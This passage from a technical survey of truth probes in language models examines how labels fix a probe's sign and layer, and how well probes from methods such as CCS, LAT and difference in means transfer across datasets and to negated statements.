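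Ensembles of principal components avoided picking up political leaning when the prompt was about facts, but they still picked up toxicity when it was about sexual content. No combination worked reliably across the three challenges. The components also differ in variance, so those with large scores can dominate the sum whatever their weights. Rescaling every component to the same variance made performance worse in the test with the professor's opinion.

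For questions that nobody can answer, there are no labels to reveal such a failure. Schouten and Bloem offer a partial check that doesn't need labels. They rewrite CCS as an eigenvalue problem, in which the eigenvalues indicate how well a dataset isolates a single feature. Eigenvalues of similar size would suggest that several features are competing. One eigenvalue far above the rest would be more reassuring, but the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts could produce that pattern too.

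## How labels fix the sign and the layer

Even when truth is the leading component, an unsupervised search returns only an axis. Researchers still have to decide which end means "true" and usually which layer to read, and most use labels for both decisions.

### Why the search leaves the sign open

The squared scores that LAT and PCA maximise are the same for v and −v. Contrast-pair PCA, for example, separates questions that score above zero from those that score below it, but does not determine which group has "Yes" as the right answer.

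In CCS, reversing both v and the constant b turns every probability p into 1 − p, which leaves the consistency loss unchanged. The confidence loss can change a little, because it rewards low probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while the reversed values, 0.1 and 0.8, give 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. This difference doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it can't determine the sign.

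On questions with two answers, the wrong sign turns an accuracy of p into 1 − p, so a direction that should score 90% scores 10%. AUROC changes in the same way. With more than two answers, the wrong sign selects the answer that originally scored lowest. If the correct answer ranks first on 60% of four-option questions and last on 10%, the wrong sign gives an accuracy of 10%, rather than the 40% that 1 − p would give.

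### The counting rule

The appendix by Zou and colleagues describes the step loosely: score the texts used to find the direction, compare the scores with the labels, and multiply v by 1 or −1. Their formula makes the sign depend on the individual text, which would require a label for every text scored. The code is clearer. panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (2024), which its developer adapted from theirs, sets one sign per layer as follows:

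1. Subtract the average training activation from each activation, and take the dot product with v.
2. Sort the scores into groups, one for each question's candidate answers.
3. Find the share of groups in which the correct answer has the highest score, and the share in which it has the lowest.
4. Reverse v if the "lowest" share is larger. Otherwise keep it, even in a tie.

Suppose the correct answer scores highest on 4 of 25 four-option questions, lowest on 14, and in between on 7. The rule reverses the direction, which then gets 14 of the 25 right. The seven questions in between and the size of the gaps between scores don't affect the sign. With two answers per question, every question counts equally, and the rule picks the sign that gets more questions right.

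Mallen and colleagues reverse a direction if its AUROC on labelled examples is below 0.5. Unlike the counting rule, AUROC also compares answers to different questions. For CCS and contrast-pair PCA, they instead fit a logistic curve to the labelled scores and use its slope to set the sign. They report that this occasionally gives a different sign from AUROC, probably mostly for weak directions, whose AUROC is close to 0.5.

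### How many labels the sign needs

Suppose a direction with the right sign ranks a fraction p of pairs correctly, and each labelled pair is an independent draw. For an odd number of pairs n, the majority picks the wrong sign with probability

P(wrong) = Σₖ﹤ₙ⁄₂ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n.

| Accuracy with the right sign | 5 labelled pairs | 25 pairs | 101 pairs |
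|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 70% | 16% | 1.7% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.04% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Fixing the sign of a good direction takes very few labels. If the direction is 80% accurate, choosing the sign that classifies most of five labelled pairs correctly gives the wrong sign about one time in 17. Seven pairs reduce the risk to 3%. With six pairs, the risk is exactly the same as with five, because ties become possible and keeping PCA's arbitrary sign in a tie amounts to tossing a coin.

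Weak directions are much more expensive. To keep the risk near 5%, a researcher needs roughly

n ≈ 2.7 p(1 − p)/(p − ½)²

pairs, which is about 65 at 60% accuracy and 270 at 55%. The wrong sign also costs less there, since it only turns 55% into 45%.

The rule chooses the sign more reliably on questions with more than two options. On two-option questions, 50% accuracy is chance, so no number of labels can determine the sign. On four-option questions, 50% accuracy can mean that the correct answer ranks first half the time and last a tenth of the time. With 25 such questions, the rule would then choose the wrong sign well under 1% of the time.

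Zou and colleagues used 25, five or six labelled examples for TruthfulQA, depending on the source. With five or six examples, a wrong sign or an unrepresentative sample could plausibly cause an occasional very poor run.

The calculation also assumes that the labelled pairs resemble the questions the probe will be used on. If the correct sign differs between the source and target datasets, adding source labels makes choosing the wrong sign for the target more likely.

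### Source labels, target labels and the better of the two

For a transfer test, what matters is which dataset supplies the labels for the sign.

| How the sign is set | Used by | Score on the target if the direction inverts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the source | Mallen and colleagues | Below 50% |
| A labelled sample from the target | Anyone with labels there | Usually above 50% |
| The better accuracy on the test set | Burns and colleagues | Never below 50% |
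| The better AUROC | Canavan and colleagues | Never below 0.5 on the data that set the sign |

Suppose a researcher sets a direction's sign on the source dataset and tests it on four targets, where it scores 85%, 70%, 45% and 20%, a poor average of 55%. If the researcher instead takes the better sign on each target, the same direction scores 85%, 70%, 55% and 80%, and the average rises to 72.5%. The higher average hides that the direction is close to useless on the third target and points the wrong way on the fourth.

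When source labels set the sign, a high average means that the finished probe works on the target. An average that uses the better of the two signs supports only the weaker claim that the axis carries information about truth there. That is still worth knowing, but this second average would be a poor guide to how the probe behaves in use, and it would be most misleading for negated statements, on which some directions invert.

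Burns and colleagues took the better sign "for simplicity", and their transfer results therefore cannot reveal an inversion. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger describes the practice as extracting one bit of information from the test labels. The bit raises the baseline. A direction that guesses at random on n questions will average about

0.5 + 0.4/√n

once its sign is free. That is 58% on 25 questions but only 52% on 400, the size of most of their test sets, so luck alone is a small problem. The larger problem is that even a random direction can have a real correlation with truth, positive or negative, as Roger's untrained probes showed.

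As a baseline, Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random directions, set each one's sign so that its AUROC on the source was at least 0.5, and then measured its AUROC on the target. Since the random directions get the same help from labels as the trained ones, anything a trained probe achieves beyond them must come from the search for a direction. In one test, they let the unsupervised methods search all the examples, including hard questions in the contexts where the model had learned to give false answers. They set the sign in that test using correct labels as an "oracle", an advantage a real user wouldn't have.

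Canavan and colleagues chose the sign that maximised AUROC for CCS and contrast-pair PCA. They say they followed Burns and colleagues, which suggests that they used the test labels. The easy-to-hard probe in the same comparison got its sign from number comparisons, so unlike the unsupervised methods, it could score below 0.5 on the harder task. The failures of the unsupervised methods are more convincing because they happened despite this help. In the malware experiment, some help was unavoidable because AUROC is undefined when every training example is safe, so the sign has to come from other data.

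A target dataset of questions that nobody can answer has no labels, so the sign must be set using questions people can answer. Both the sign and the axis then have to transfer to the target.

### Fixing the sign with "and" and "or"

Burns and colleagues propose a way to find the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Cats are reptiles" in the other. If the groups correspond to truth, exactly one of the statements is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The researcher runs both compounds through the probe, and the group in which it puts the "and" statement is the false one.

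The word "and" can show whether the labels "true" and "false" have been swapped, because it treats the two truth values differently. If someone swapped the labels throughout, every "and" would behave like "or". Knowing what "and" and "or" mean is therefore enough to tell which labels are correct, even without any knowledge of the statements' subject matter. Negation can't reveal a swap, because it turns true into false and false into true and so behaves the same under either labeling.

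Burns and colleagues offer this as something that works in principle, provided the model can evaluate conjunctions. The probe also has to work on compound statements after training on simple ones, which is a transfer problem of its own. And the words themselves might shift the scores. Let w be the amount by which "or" raises a score compared with "and", regardless of truth, and t the amount due to truth. For two statements from different groups,

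score("or") − score("and") = w + t

For two statements from the same group, both compounds have the same truth value, so their difference is only w. Subtracting one difference from the other leaves t, which has the sign the researcher wants. Compounds are easy to write, so the researcher could average over thousands of them. That would remove chance errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a probe that scores every compound by its last clause.

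### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually also use labels to choose the layer, and this choice can matter more than one would expect. Zou and colleagues report LAT's accuracy on TruthfulQA for both the layer they picked using validation examples and the layer that did best on the test, with each figure averaged over 15 runs.

| Accuracy (%) | Validated layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, ARC | 49.6 | 55.5 |
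| 13 billion, generated examples | 53.1 | 56.0 |
| 13 billion, sample questions | 54.2 | 64.2 |
| 70 billion, ARC | 65.9 | 68.1 |
| 70 billion, generated examples | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| 70 billion, sample questions | 69.8 | 71.0 |

The right-hand column is an upper bound, because finding the best layer requires the test labels. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the validated layer comes close to that bound. For the 13-billion-parameter model, asking the model to rate each answer scored 50.3%. LAT with ARC examples falls just short of that score at the validated layer and beats it by five points at the best layer.

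The ten-point gap in the third row comes from using the same six sample questions to find the direction and pick the layer. Accuracy on six questions can take only seven values, so at least six of the model's 40 layers must have had the same accuracy. The best-layer score also had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so the gap varied a good deal between runs.

A small validation set can also make a useless layer look excellent. On five two-option questions, a direction that guesses at random gets all five right or all five wrong with probability 1/16, and the free choice of sign turns both outcomes into a perfect score. If 40 layers guessed independently, the chance that at least one would look perfect is

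1 − (15/16)⁴⁰ ≈ 92%

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real risk is lower. Still, five questions are usually enough to determine the sign of a good direction, but far too few to choose among 40 layers.

Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by reading the last layer by default. For models with an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer, they used whichever part generally gave the lower CCS loss, a choice that needs no labels. But for two of their six models, CCS did better in the middle of the network than at the end. Roger found that adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer badly hurt CCS in the last layer of GPT-J, and that reading the activations eight layers earlier gave better results on such text.

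The best layer on the source need not be the best on the target either. Mallen and colleagues saw that late layers transferred less predictably than middle ones, so they deliberately don't pick the layer with the highest source score. Their rule takes the earliest layer l that satisfies

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5)

with both values measured on labelled source data. If the highest AUROC is 0.90, any layer at 0.88 or above qualifies and the earliest one wins. The rule gives up a little accuracy on the source in the hope of better transfer, and it needs enough labels to measure AUROC to within a few hundredths.

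Canavan and colleagues probed the layer where CCS did best on school mathematics problems that had no added distractions. This choice required labels and may have favoured CCS over the other probes, which had to use the same layer.

### Is "unsupervised" still a fair name?

Zou and colleagues call LAT unsupervised because it extracts the direction without labels. Mallen and colleagues more carefully describe CCS as "largely unsupervised". Canavan and colleagues refer to "completely unsupervised methods" in the same sentence where they raise the problem of the sign.

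The same question came up in 2024 in the comments on an online comparison of probing methods. A reader guessed that the methods marked as unsupervised used labels to tell true from false after finding a vector, and suggested saying so. The author agreed and added a footnote, also noting there that labels were used to pick one true and one false answer per question.

For the sign alone, the name seems fair. Labels can only choose between v and −v, so a misconception shared by the labellers can't tilt the axis, as it could with a supervised probe. The labels don't even have to be very good. If the direction is right on a fraction p of pairs, the labels on a fraction q, and their errors are independent, the two agree on a fraction

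pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7 this is 62%, so the majority still points the right way, given enough pairs.

Using labels to choose the layer as well as the sign makes the method less unsupervised, because forty layers and two signs give 80 candidates. If common belief and truth are strongest in different layers, choosing with labels that contain popular errors will favour the layer that matches those errors. A researcher who also uses labels to choose among five components and four token positions has 1,600 candidates, and only the step that produces them is unsupervised.

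Burns, replying to Roger, argued that the split between training and test data matters less for an unsupervised method, because the aim is to find a direction that gives correct answers to questions beyond human ability. This is reasonable for the axis, which a researcher can find from those questions without labels, but not for a sign or layer chosen with labels from easier questions. A supervised probe would be a fairer baseline if it got the same labels. If researchers use 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and layer of a LAT direction, they should compare that direction with a difference in means computed from the same 25 examples.

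## Transfer between question-answering datasets

After choosing a direction's sign and layer, a researcher can test it on a dataset with different questions and answer words. Burns and colleagues ran an early test of this for unsupervised directions, using ten datasets of two-option questions. For each target dataset, they used whichever sign worked better, and they normalised the activations separately for each dataset.

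Therefore, only the direction came from the source dataset. The average activations for "Yes" and "No", or for "Positive" and "Negative", came from the target's own texts. Subtracting these averages removes any shift caused by the new template, as well as the difference between the two answer words. This step needs no labels, but it needs a batch of target questions with a rough balance between the two answers, so the method can't score a single new sentence on its own.

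### Contrast-consistent search on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues used contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find a direction on each dataset, then tested it on all the others. On most datasets, it did about as well as a direction found on that dataset. Directions from Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, compared with 71.2% without transfer, a difference well within the noise. They suggest that easy tasks such as sentiment make good sources because right and wrong answers differ more sharply in the activations. Directions from film reviews and encyclopaedia topics transferred with similar accuracy, although the two tasks have little in common.

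Fitting CCS on all ten datasets at once gave an average of 71.5%, so a more varied source hardly helped. The exception was T0, which rose from 77.6% to 84.8%.

Contrast-pair PCA went through the same transfer tests, but its results appear only in charts, with no average in the text. Similar transfer would not be surprising, because the two methods use the same pairs and normalising step, and contrast-pair PCA was only 1.1 points behind when the source and target datasets were the same.

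For comparison, a supervised probe trained on the target dataset averaged 83.7%. The Amazon direction's 71.8% is 86% of that score. The models' own calibrated answers, at 67.2%, reached 80% of it, and guessing would reach 60% of it.

### Eight algorithms on eighteen datasets

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, which mishajw published in February 2024, uses the same kind of ratio in a much larger comparison. It covers eight algorithms: LAT with random pairs, plain PCA, grouped PCA, CCS, difference in means, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), logistic regression, and grouped logistic regression, which first subtracts the average activation for each question. The activations come from the last token in Llama-2-13b-chat, at every fourth layer, ten layers in total.

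The 18 datasets come from three earlier papers, and each family has its own prompt format.

| Family | Datasets | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Eight, including film reviews, news topics and yes-or-no questions | A question with two choices, ending in one of them |
| Zou and colleagues | Five: OpenbookQA, CommonsenseQA, RACE and two ARC sets | A question and one of several answers, then "The probability of the answer being plausible is" |
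| Marks and Tegmark | Five: cities, Spanish translations, number comparisons and two sets of compound statements | A bare statement |

Combining eight algorithms, 18 datasets and ten layers gives 1,440 probes. Testing each on all 18 datasets gives 25,920 evaluations. Each probe had 400 training questions and up to 2,000 test questions.

For most datasets, mishajw checked whether the correct answer to a question scored higher than the wrong ones. This needs no threshold, so shifting the scores of all the answers to a question equally doesn't change the result. The statements in the two compound datasets aren't grouped this way, so for those mishajw used whichever threshold gave the best accuracy on the target dataset.

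### Recovered accuracy

A score of 68% on a hard dataset can be better than 75% on an easy one. To allow for this, mishajw gives each target a ceiling. All 80 combinations of algorithm and layer are trained on the target's own training questions. The combination with the highest accuracy on validation questions supplies the ceiling, which is its accuracy on the test questions. A probe from another dataset then gets

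recovered accuracy = accuracy on the target / ceiling

with a maximum of 100%.

If the ceiling is 80%, a transferred probe that scores 68% recovers 85%. A probe that guesses on two-option questions scores 50% and recovers 62.5%. The scale therefore starts well above zero, and its starting point depends on the ceiling:

| Ceiling | Guessing recovers | Accuracy needed to recover 80% | Share of the gap between guessing and ceiling |
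|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71% | 56% | 30% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 64% | 47% |
| 90% | 56% | 72% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 60% |

In the first row, a probe that is right on 56% of questions, barely better than a coin toss, recovers 80%.

One reader of the post thought that a random probe would recover 100%. mishajw replied that the ceiling is the best result across all the algorithms, so a random probe would probably do poorly against it. This answers the objection but doesn't resolve the milder problem shown in the table. The size of that problem depends on the 18 ceilings. mishajw checked the ceilings and found them sensible, though the text of the post gives only one, 99.3% for city statements joined with "and".

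The obvious repair is to subtract the score for guessing from both numbers before dividing. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more general version:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The baseline for a probe is the accuracy a simple classifier can reach without the language model. For the Marks and Tegmark datasets, Garg trained such classifiers on short sequences of words and letters. They were near chance on the city statements but reached 99% on "larger than" statements and 97% on "smaller than" ones, because the wording of the numbers predicts the answer. A probe trained and tested on either of these number datasets therefore shows very little about the model.

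Transfer removes most of this advantage. When Garg trained the wording classifier on both kinds of number comparison and tested it on Spanish translations, accuracy fell to 49%. Marks and Tegmark's supervised difference-in-means probes scored 97% on the same transfer. Guessing is therefore a reasonable baseline when the source and target datasets share little vocabulary. The baseline could be higher for transfer between Amazon reviews and film reviews, because the same words of praise occur in both.

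### What the 36% figure means

The main result is that 36% of the probes from layer 13 onwards recovered more than 80%. Probes from layer 9 and earlier did poorly. mishajw gives the 36% in the introduction without mentioning that it covers only the later layers. Seven of the ten layers are in that range, so if no probe from an earlier layer recovered more than 80%, the share of all 1,440 probes that did is about 25%.

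For two-option targets with ceilings between 80% and 100%, a probe that recovers 80% of the ceiling closes about half the gap between guessing and the best available probe, or slightly more. The threshold is harder to reach on four-option questions, assuming that accuracy there means ranking the correct answer first. Guessing then scores 25%, and with a ceiling of 80% a probe has to close 71% of the gap. Many probes therefore carried over substantial information, but most of them still fell short of a fairly modest threshold.

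mishajw takes the result as evidence for a single general notion of truth in the model, and offers two explanations for why recovery was incomplete. Other features might interfere with the truth direction in ways that differ between datasets, or the model might represent truth in several distinct but highly correlated ways. Sampling error is a duller possibility. A probe trained on 400 questions has thousands of coordinates to estimate, so it could miss part of a common direction even if nothing interfered with it.

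The best probe, a difference in means computed on DBpedia (encyclopaedia topics) at layer 21, recovered 92.8% of the ceiling accuracy on average. If the ceiling on two-option questions is 80% to 100%, the probe closes 81% to 86% of the gap between chance and the ceiling.

mishajw chose this probe by comparing every pair of probes on the datasets that neither was trained on, then picking the one with the most wins. Otherwise, a probe trained on a difficult dataset would have an unfair advantage on it. The choice was based on validation questions and the 92.8% was measured on test questions, so a lucky fit to the validation questions can't explain the score. But both steps used the same 18 datasets, and the probe was chosen from more than 1,400, so it would probably score somewhat lower on a new dataset. Changing its algorithm, training dataset or layer one at a time made little difference,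 which suggests that the result was not a fluke.

### Which algorithms transferred best

The algorithms' average scores across sources and layers differed little. Supervised methods did better than unsupervised ones, grouped PCA did significantly better than plain PCA, and LDA was clearly the worst. The size of the gap between LAT and plain PCA is unclear, because mishajw charts their averages but doesn't give the numbers in the text. The two should score about the same, because with random pairs they estimate nearly the same direction, apart from the effect of normalising.

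The gain from grouping fits the theory. Grouping made less difference to logistic regression, which also makes sense because training on labels already discourages reliance on variation unrelated to truth.

LDA did better than the other methods on the dataset it was trained on and worse on other datasets. LDA had seemed the most likely place for a bug, but mishajw pointed out that the implementation just called a standard library. One of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* replied that they had seen the same pattern. The likely reason is that LDA corrects for noise with a matrix, Σ, which it estimates from too few examples. Each Llama-2-13b activation has 5,120 numbers, but 400 questions with two answers each give only 800 activations. The estimated noise is therefore zero or close to it in many directions, and a correction based on such estimates fits the quirks of the training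 dataset.

Difference in means produced the best probe of all here, which conflicts somewhat with the view of Zou, LAT's first author. Zou wrote in an online discussion that ordinary linear probing often does not generalise well, and warned against equating it with LAT. The first claim holds here for LDA but not for difference in means. Difference in means is not always the best supervised method, however. Ying and colleagues compared it with LDA and logistic regression for transfer between types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, and chose logistic regression.

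One LAT result can be put on a similar scale. In the TruthfulQA test by Zou and colleagues, LAT scored 49.6% on the same Llama-2-13b-chat model with a direction from ARC and 54.2% with one from TruthfulQA's own sample questions, so the ARC direction recovered 92% of the second score. With the best layer for the sample questions, the second score rises to 64.2%, and the ARC direction recovers only 77% of it.

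*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports a rerun of LAT that mostly reproduced the original scores. The rerun gave 54.3% for the sample questions and came within half a point of the original on ARC and CommonsenseQA. On RACE, it scored much lower, at 57.1% instead of 62.9% for the 13-billion-parameter base model and 62.7% instead of 72.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. These results don't involve transfer, but they show that LAT scores on the same dataset can differ by as much as 9.4 points between two implementations.

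### Which datasets transferred best

When mishajw clustered the datasets by how well probes transferred between them, they again fell into the same three families. The datasets of Burns and colleagues were the best both as sources, on which probes are trained, and as targets, on which they are tested. The datasets of Zou and colleagues were better sources than those of Marks and Tegmark, but worse targets.

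Family size affects a probe's average across targets, so a higher average does not necessarily mean that sentiment and topic questions produce better truth probes. A probe trained on one of the eight Burns datasets has seven close relatives among its 17 other targets, while a probe from either of the other families has four. Suppose every probe recovered 95% within its family and 75% outside it. The average would be 83% for the Burns probes and just under 80% for the rest, so only the Burns probes would pass the 80% threshold, even though all the probes are equally good.

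The clusters may also mostly reflect format rather than subject matter, since each family has its own template, number of answers and kind of last token. In the Burns datasets the last token is part of the answer, while in Zou's it is part of a fixed phrase that prompts the model to judge the answer. mishajw suggests that probes from the other two families may have overfitted to the token where the truth of the text becomes clear, which would explain why probes transfer poorly to Zou's datasets. Testing this would require the same questions in all three formats.

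The dataset from Marks and Tegmark that mishajw calls cities also contains their negated city statements, and the translation and number-comparison datasets likewise combine two opposite forms. The *Geometry of Truth* researcher thought this mixing probably explained the datasets' poor transfer. In that researcher's own tests on the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated statements to the source improved transfer to other negated statements but usually made transfer to plain ones slightly worse. For example, city statements alone were a better source for Spanish translations than city statements mixed with their negations.

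This might partly explain the study's strangest result. City statements joined with "and", which mishajw did not mix with negations, were the best source of the 18 datasets. A low ceiling can't explain this, because a source's score depends on the ceilings of the other datasets. The lack of negations can't fully explain it, because city statements joined with "or" were also unmixed and did much worse. The *Geometry of Truth* researcher had never seen the "or" statements transfer well and didn't know why.

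The choice of layer could also affect the comparison. Poulis and colleagues found that supervised probes could detect truth in early to middle layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic. In mishajw's study, the source and target datasets have to share a layer, so poor transfer between facts and calculations may be partly due to using a layer that works badly for one of them.

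### Truth or likelihood

To check whether the probes detected more than how likely a text is, mishajw tested them all on TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers often sound likely. By this test, 94.6% of the probes that recovered more than 80% elsewhere detected something beyond likelihood. Many of these probes did worse than prompting the model for a calibrated judgement.

Likelihood is a fairly weak baseline on TruthfulQA. For this model, picking the most probable answer scores only 35.9%, while the rating prompt of Zou and colleagues scores 50.3%. A probe that scored 45% would beat likelihood but still be less useful than the prompt. The comparison with likelihood does make it hard to argue that the probes that transferred well measured only likelihood, but they could still measure a mixture of likelihood and truth.

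Another reader of the post objected that some of TruthfulQA's labels can go out of date, such as the answer to which countries work longer hours than Mexico, and that others are debatable. The debatable questions include whether "you" are conscious and what belief of "yours" people find controversial. The options for the second include "I have no comment."

Apart from a few wrong labels, questions like these raise the problem that if cautious answers are often the correct ones, a direction that detects caution will predict correctness better than likelihood does without representing truth. mishajw accepted a related point, that TruthfulQA may not separate what is true from what people believe. The *Geometry of Truth* researcher recommended negated statements as an alternative check, because truth and likelihood are negatively correlated on them.

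### Other models and newer tests

Nobody seems to have rerun the eight-way comparison on a newer model. Model size appears to matter even within the Llama-2 family. When mishajw first ran some of the experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were very different, and *The Geometry of Truth* reported that supervised probes transferred better as the models grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters.

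Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, obtained much worse transfer with supervised probes on Llama-2-7b-chat. They trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on eight other datasets:

| Accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA | Average on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3 | 54.4 |
| Difference in means | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Asking the model | 63.0 | 63.3 |

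The two studies differ in model size, model source and how they score a probe. Liu and colleagues classify each text by whether its score is above zero, without first subtracting an average. A new template that shifts every score can therefore lower their accuracies, but not mishajw's. Some of the drop in the table may be due to the threshold, but we can't tell how much from the accuracies alone.

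When Liu and colleagues trained on more than 40 datasets, accuracy rose to about 70% on types of task absent from the training data. About ten examples per dataset were enough, so the variety of datasets mattered more than their size. CCS, by contrast, had gained almost nothing from using all ten of its datasets at once. In supervised training, the labels specify which feature the datasets should have in common, while CCS can find any feature that is consistent across them.

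The closest test on newer models is *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, which used Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. It also covers only supervised probes. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on seven datasets to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. The probes transferred between three sets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but not to or from biology questions or mathematics problems.

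Predicting whether the model's own answer is correct differs from judging a supplied statement. A probe can predict correctness partly by detecting that a question is hard, and the signs of difficulty may well differ between arithmetic and biology questions. Poor transfer here is therefore weaker evidence against a common truth direction than it first seems.

The title refers to the angles between probes. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes with smaller angles between them tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. But two probes can be far apart in angle and still rank texts almost identically. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but if the activations have a variance of 9 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, the second coordinate hardly affects either probe's score.

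Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a measure that accounts for this:

vᵀCw / (√(vᵀCv) · √(wᵀCw))

Here v is the transferred probe, w is a probe trained on the target, and C is the target's covariance matrix. In the example, the ordinary cosine is 0 and the new measure is 0.998. On truth datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, the new measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC after transfer, compared with 44% for the ordinary cosine. On general language tasks, the figures were 94% and 6%. A value of 0.5 on the new measure corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. The measure needs target labels to find w, so it can't predict transfer to unlabelled questions. It also works less well when w is a difference in means.

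On their own, right angles between probe directions are poor evidence that a model represents truth separately for each task. The measured drops in AUROC are better evidence. Azizian and colleagues tried to reverse these drops by training on six datasets and testing on the seventh, but performance still fell well short of a probe trained on the target, and no weighted sum of the six separate directions closed the gap. Ying and colleagues trained one probe that worked in every domain they tested, but its training data included all of those domains. Like Azizian and colleagues, Liu and colleagues left whole kinds of task out of training. They trained on more than 40 datasets instead of six but reached only about 70% accuracy.

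## Transfer to negated and compound statements

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but keeps its topic, format and most of its wording. If a direction fails after such a small edit, there are fewer possible explanations than if it fails on a new question-answering dataset. Negation also helps detect the features most likely to be mistaken for truth. A direction might only track whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, or whether a sentence is probable. It would then separate true from false affirmative statements very well but rank false negated statements above true ones.

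### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's supervised probe, which had transferred well between topics. It did worse than guessing on negated scientific facts. The six probes they tested on negated statements about companies had accuracies between 0.43 and 0.56, and five were below chance.

They then made the test easier by adding plain versions of the test facts and 550 negated company statements to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 0.53 and 0.60. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that happens to correlate with truth. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training data also contained about 16,000 plain statements. Only about 3% of it was negated, so a probe could fit it well while ignoring "not".

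Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS, which is unsupervised, on pairs made of a statement and its negation. It reached a low loss, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The probe had mostly learned to detect "not". In the last layer, it gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035.

Burns and colleagues subtract each group's average activation to prevent this. Both groups then have the same average score along every direction, which makes the shortcut hard for a linear probe to use. But these figures come from a small neural network probe, which can exploit other differences between the groups. This may not fully explain the figures, since Levinstein and Herrmann tried several variants and got similar results.

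### Adding opposites to the source

Marks and Tegmark repeated the test with cleaner data. They found directions using city statements, first alone and then together with their negations, and did the same with "larger than" statements, first alone and then together with "smaller than" ones. They tested each direction on all their true/false datasets, including negated Spanish translations, compound statements and three less controlled collections of facts.

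Adding opposite statements to the training data helped in both cases. For cities, most of the gain came from the negated translations. The gain from adding "smaller than" statements is more interesting, because number comparisons look nothing like most of the test data. When trained on both kinds of comparison, logistic regression, difference in means and CCS all scored above 95% on Spanish translations in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

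CCS was the only unsupervised method in these transfer tests, because Marks and Tegmark used PCA only for plots. CCS needs pairs of opposite statements, so they could run it only on the mixed sources. In the 7-billion-parameter model, difference in means did worse than CCS and logistic regression. In the larger models, all three methods transferred better than in the smaller one and were about equally accurate on average. The one exception was difference in means trained on cities and their negations, which did poorly in the largest model for unexplained reasons.

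The negated datasets also separate truth from text probability. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between the two is −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations, so a direction that measured only probability should reverse the true and false labels on both. Many of the truth probes transferred to such datasets, so those probes must have used something besides probability.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They added each direction to the activations of false Spanish translations, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model whether the statement was true. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

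| Source and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| With negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| With negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| With negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

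Adding negations strengthened both supervised directions in the 13-billion-parameter model. The three methods had very similar accuracy on these translations but quite different effects, so accuracy alone doesn't show which direction the model uses. A large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth either, since a difference in means between probable and improbable text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model.

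### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation of the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The direction t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

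The product τp is 1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. So t_P tracks whether the claim without the negation is true, much like the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suggested.

Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 2) and μ is zero. The difference in means on plain statements then points along t_G + t_P, which is (1, 2).

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
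|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Egypt | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Egypt | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

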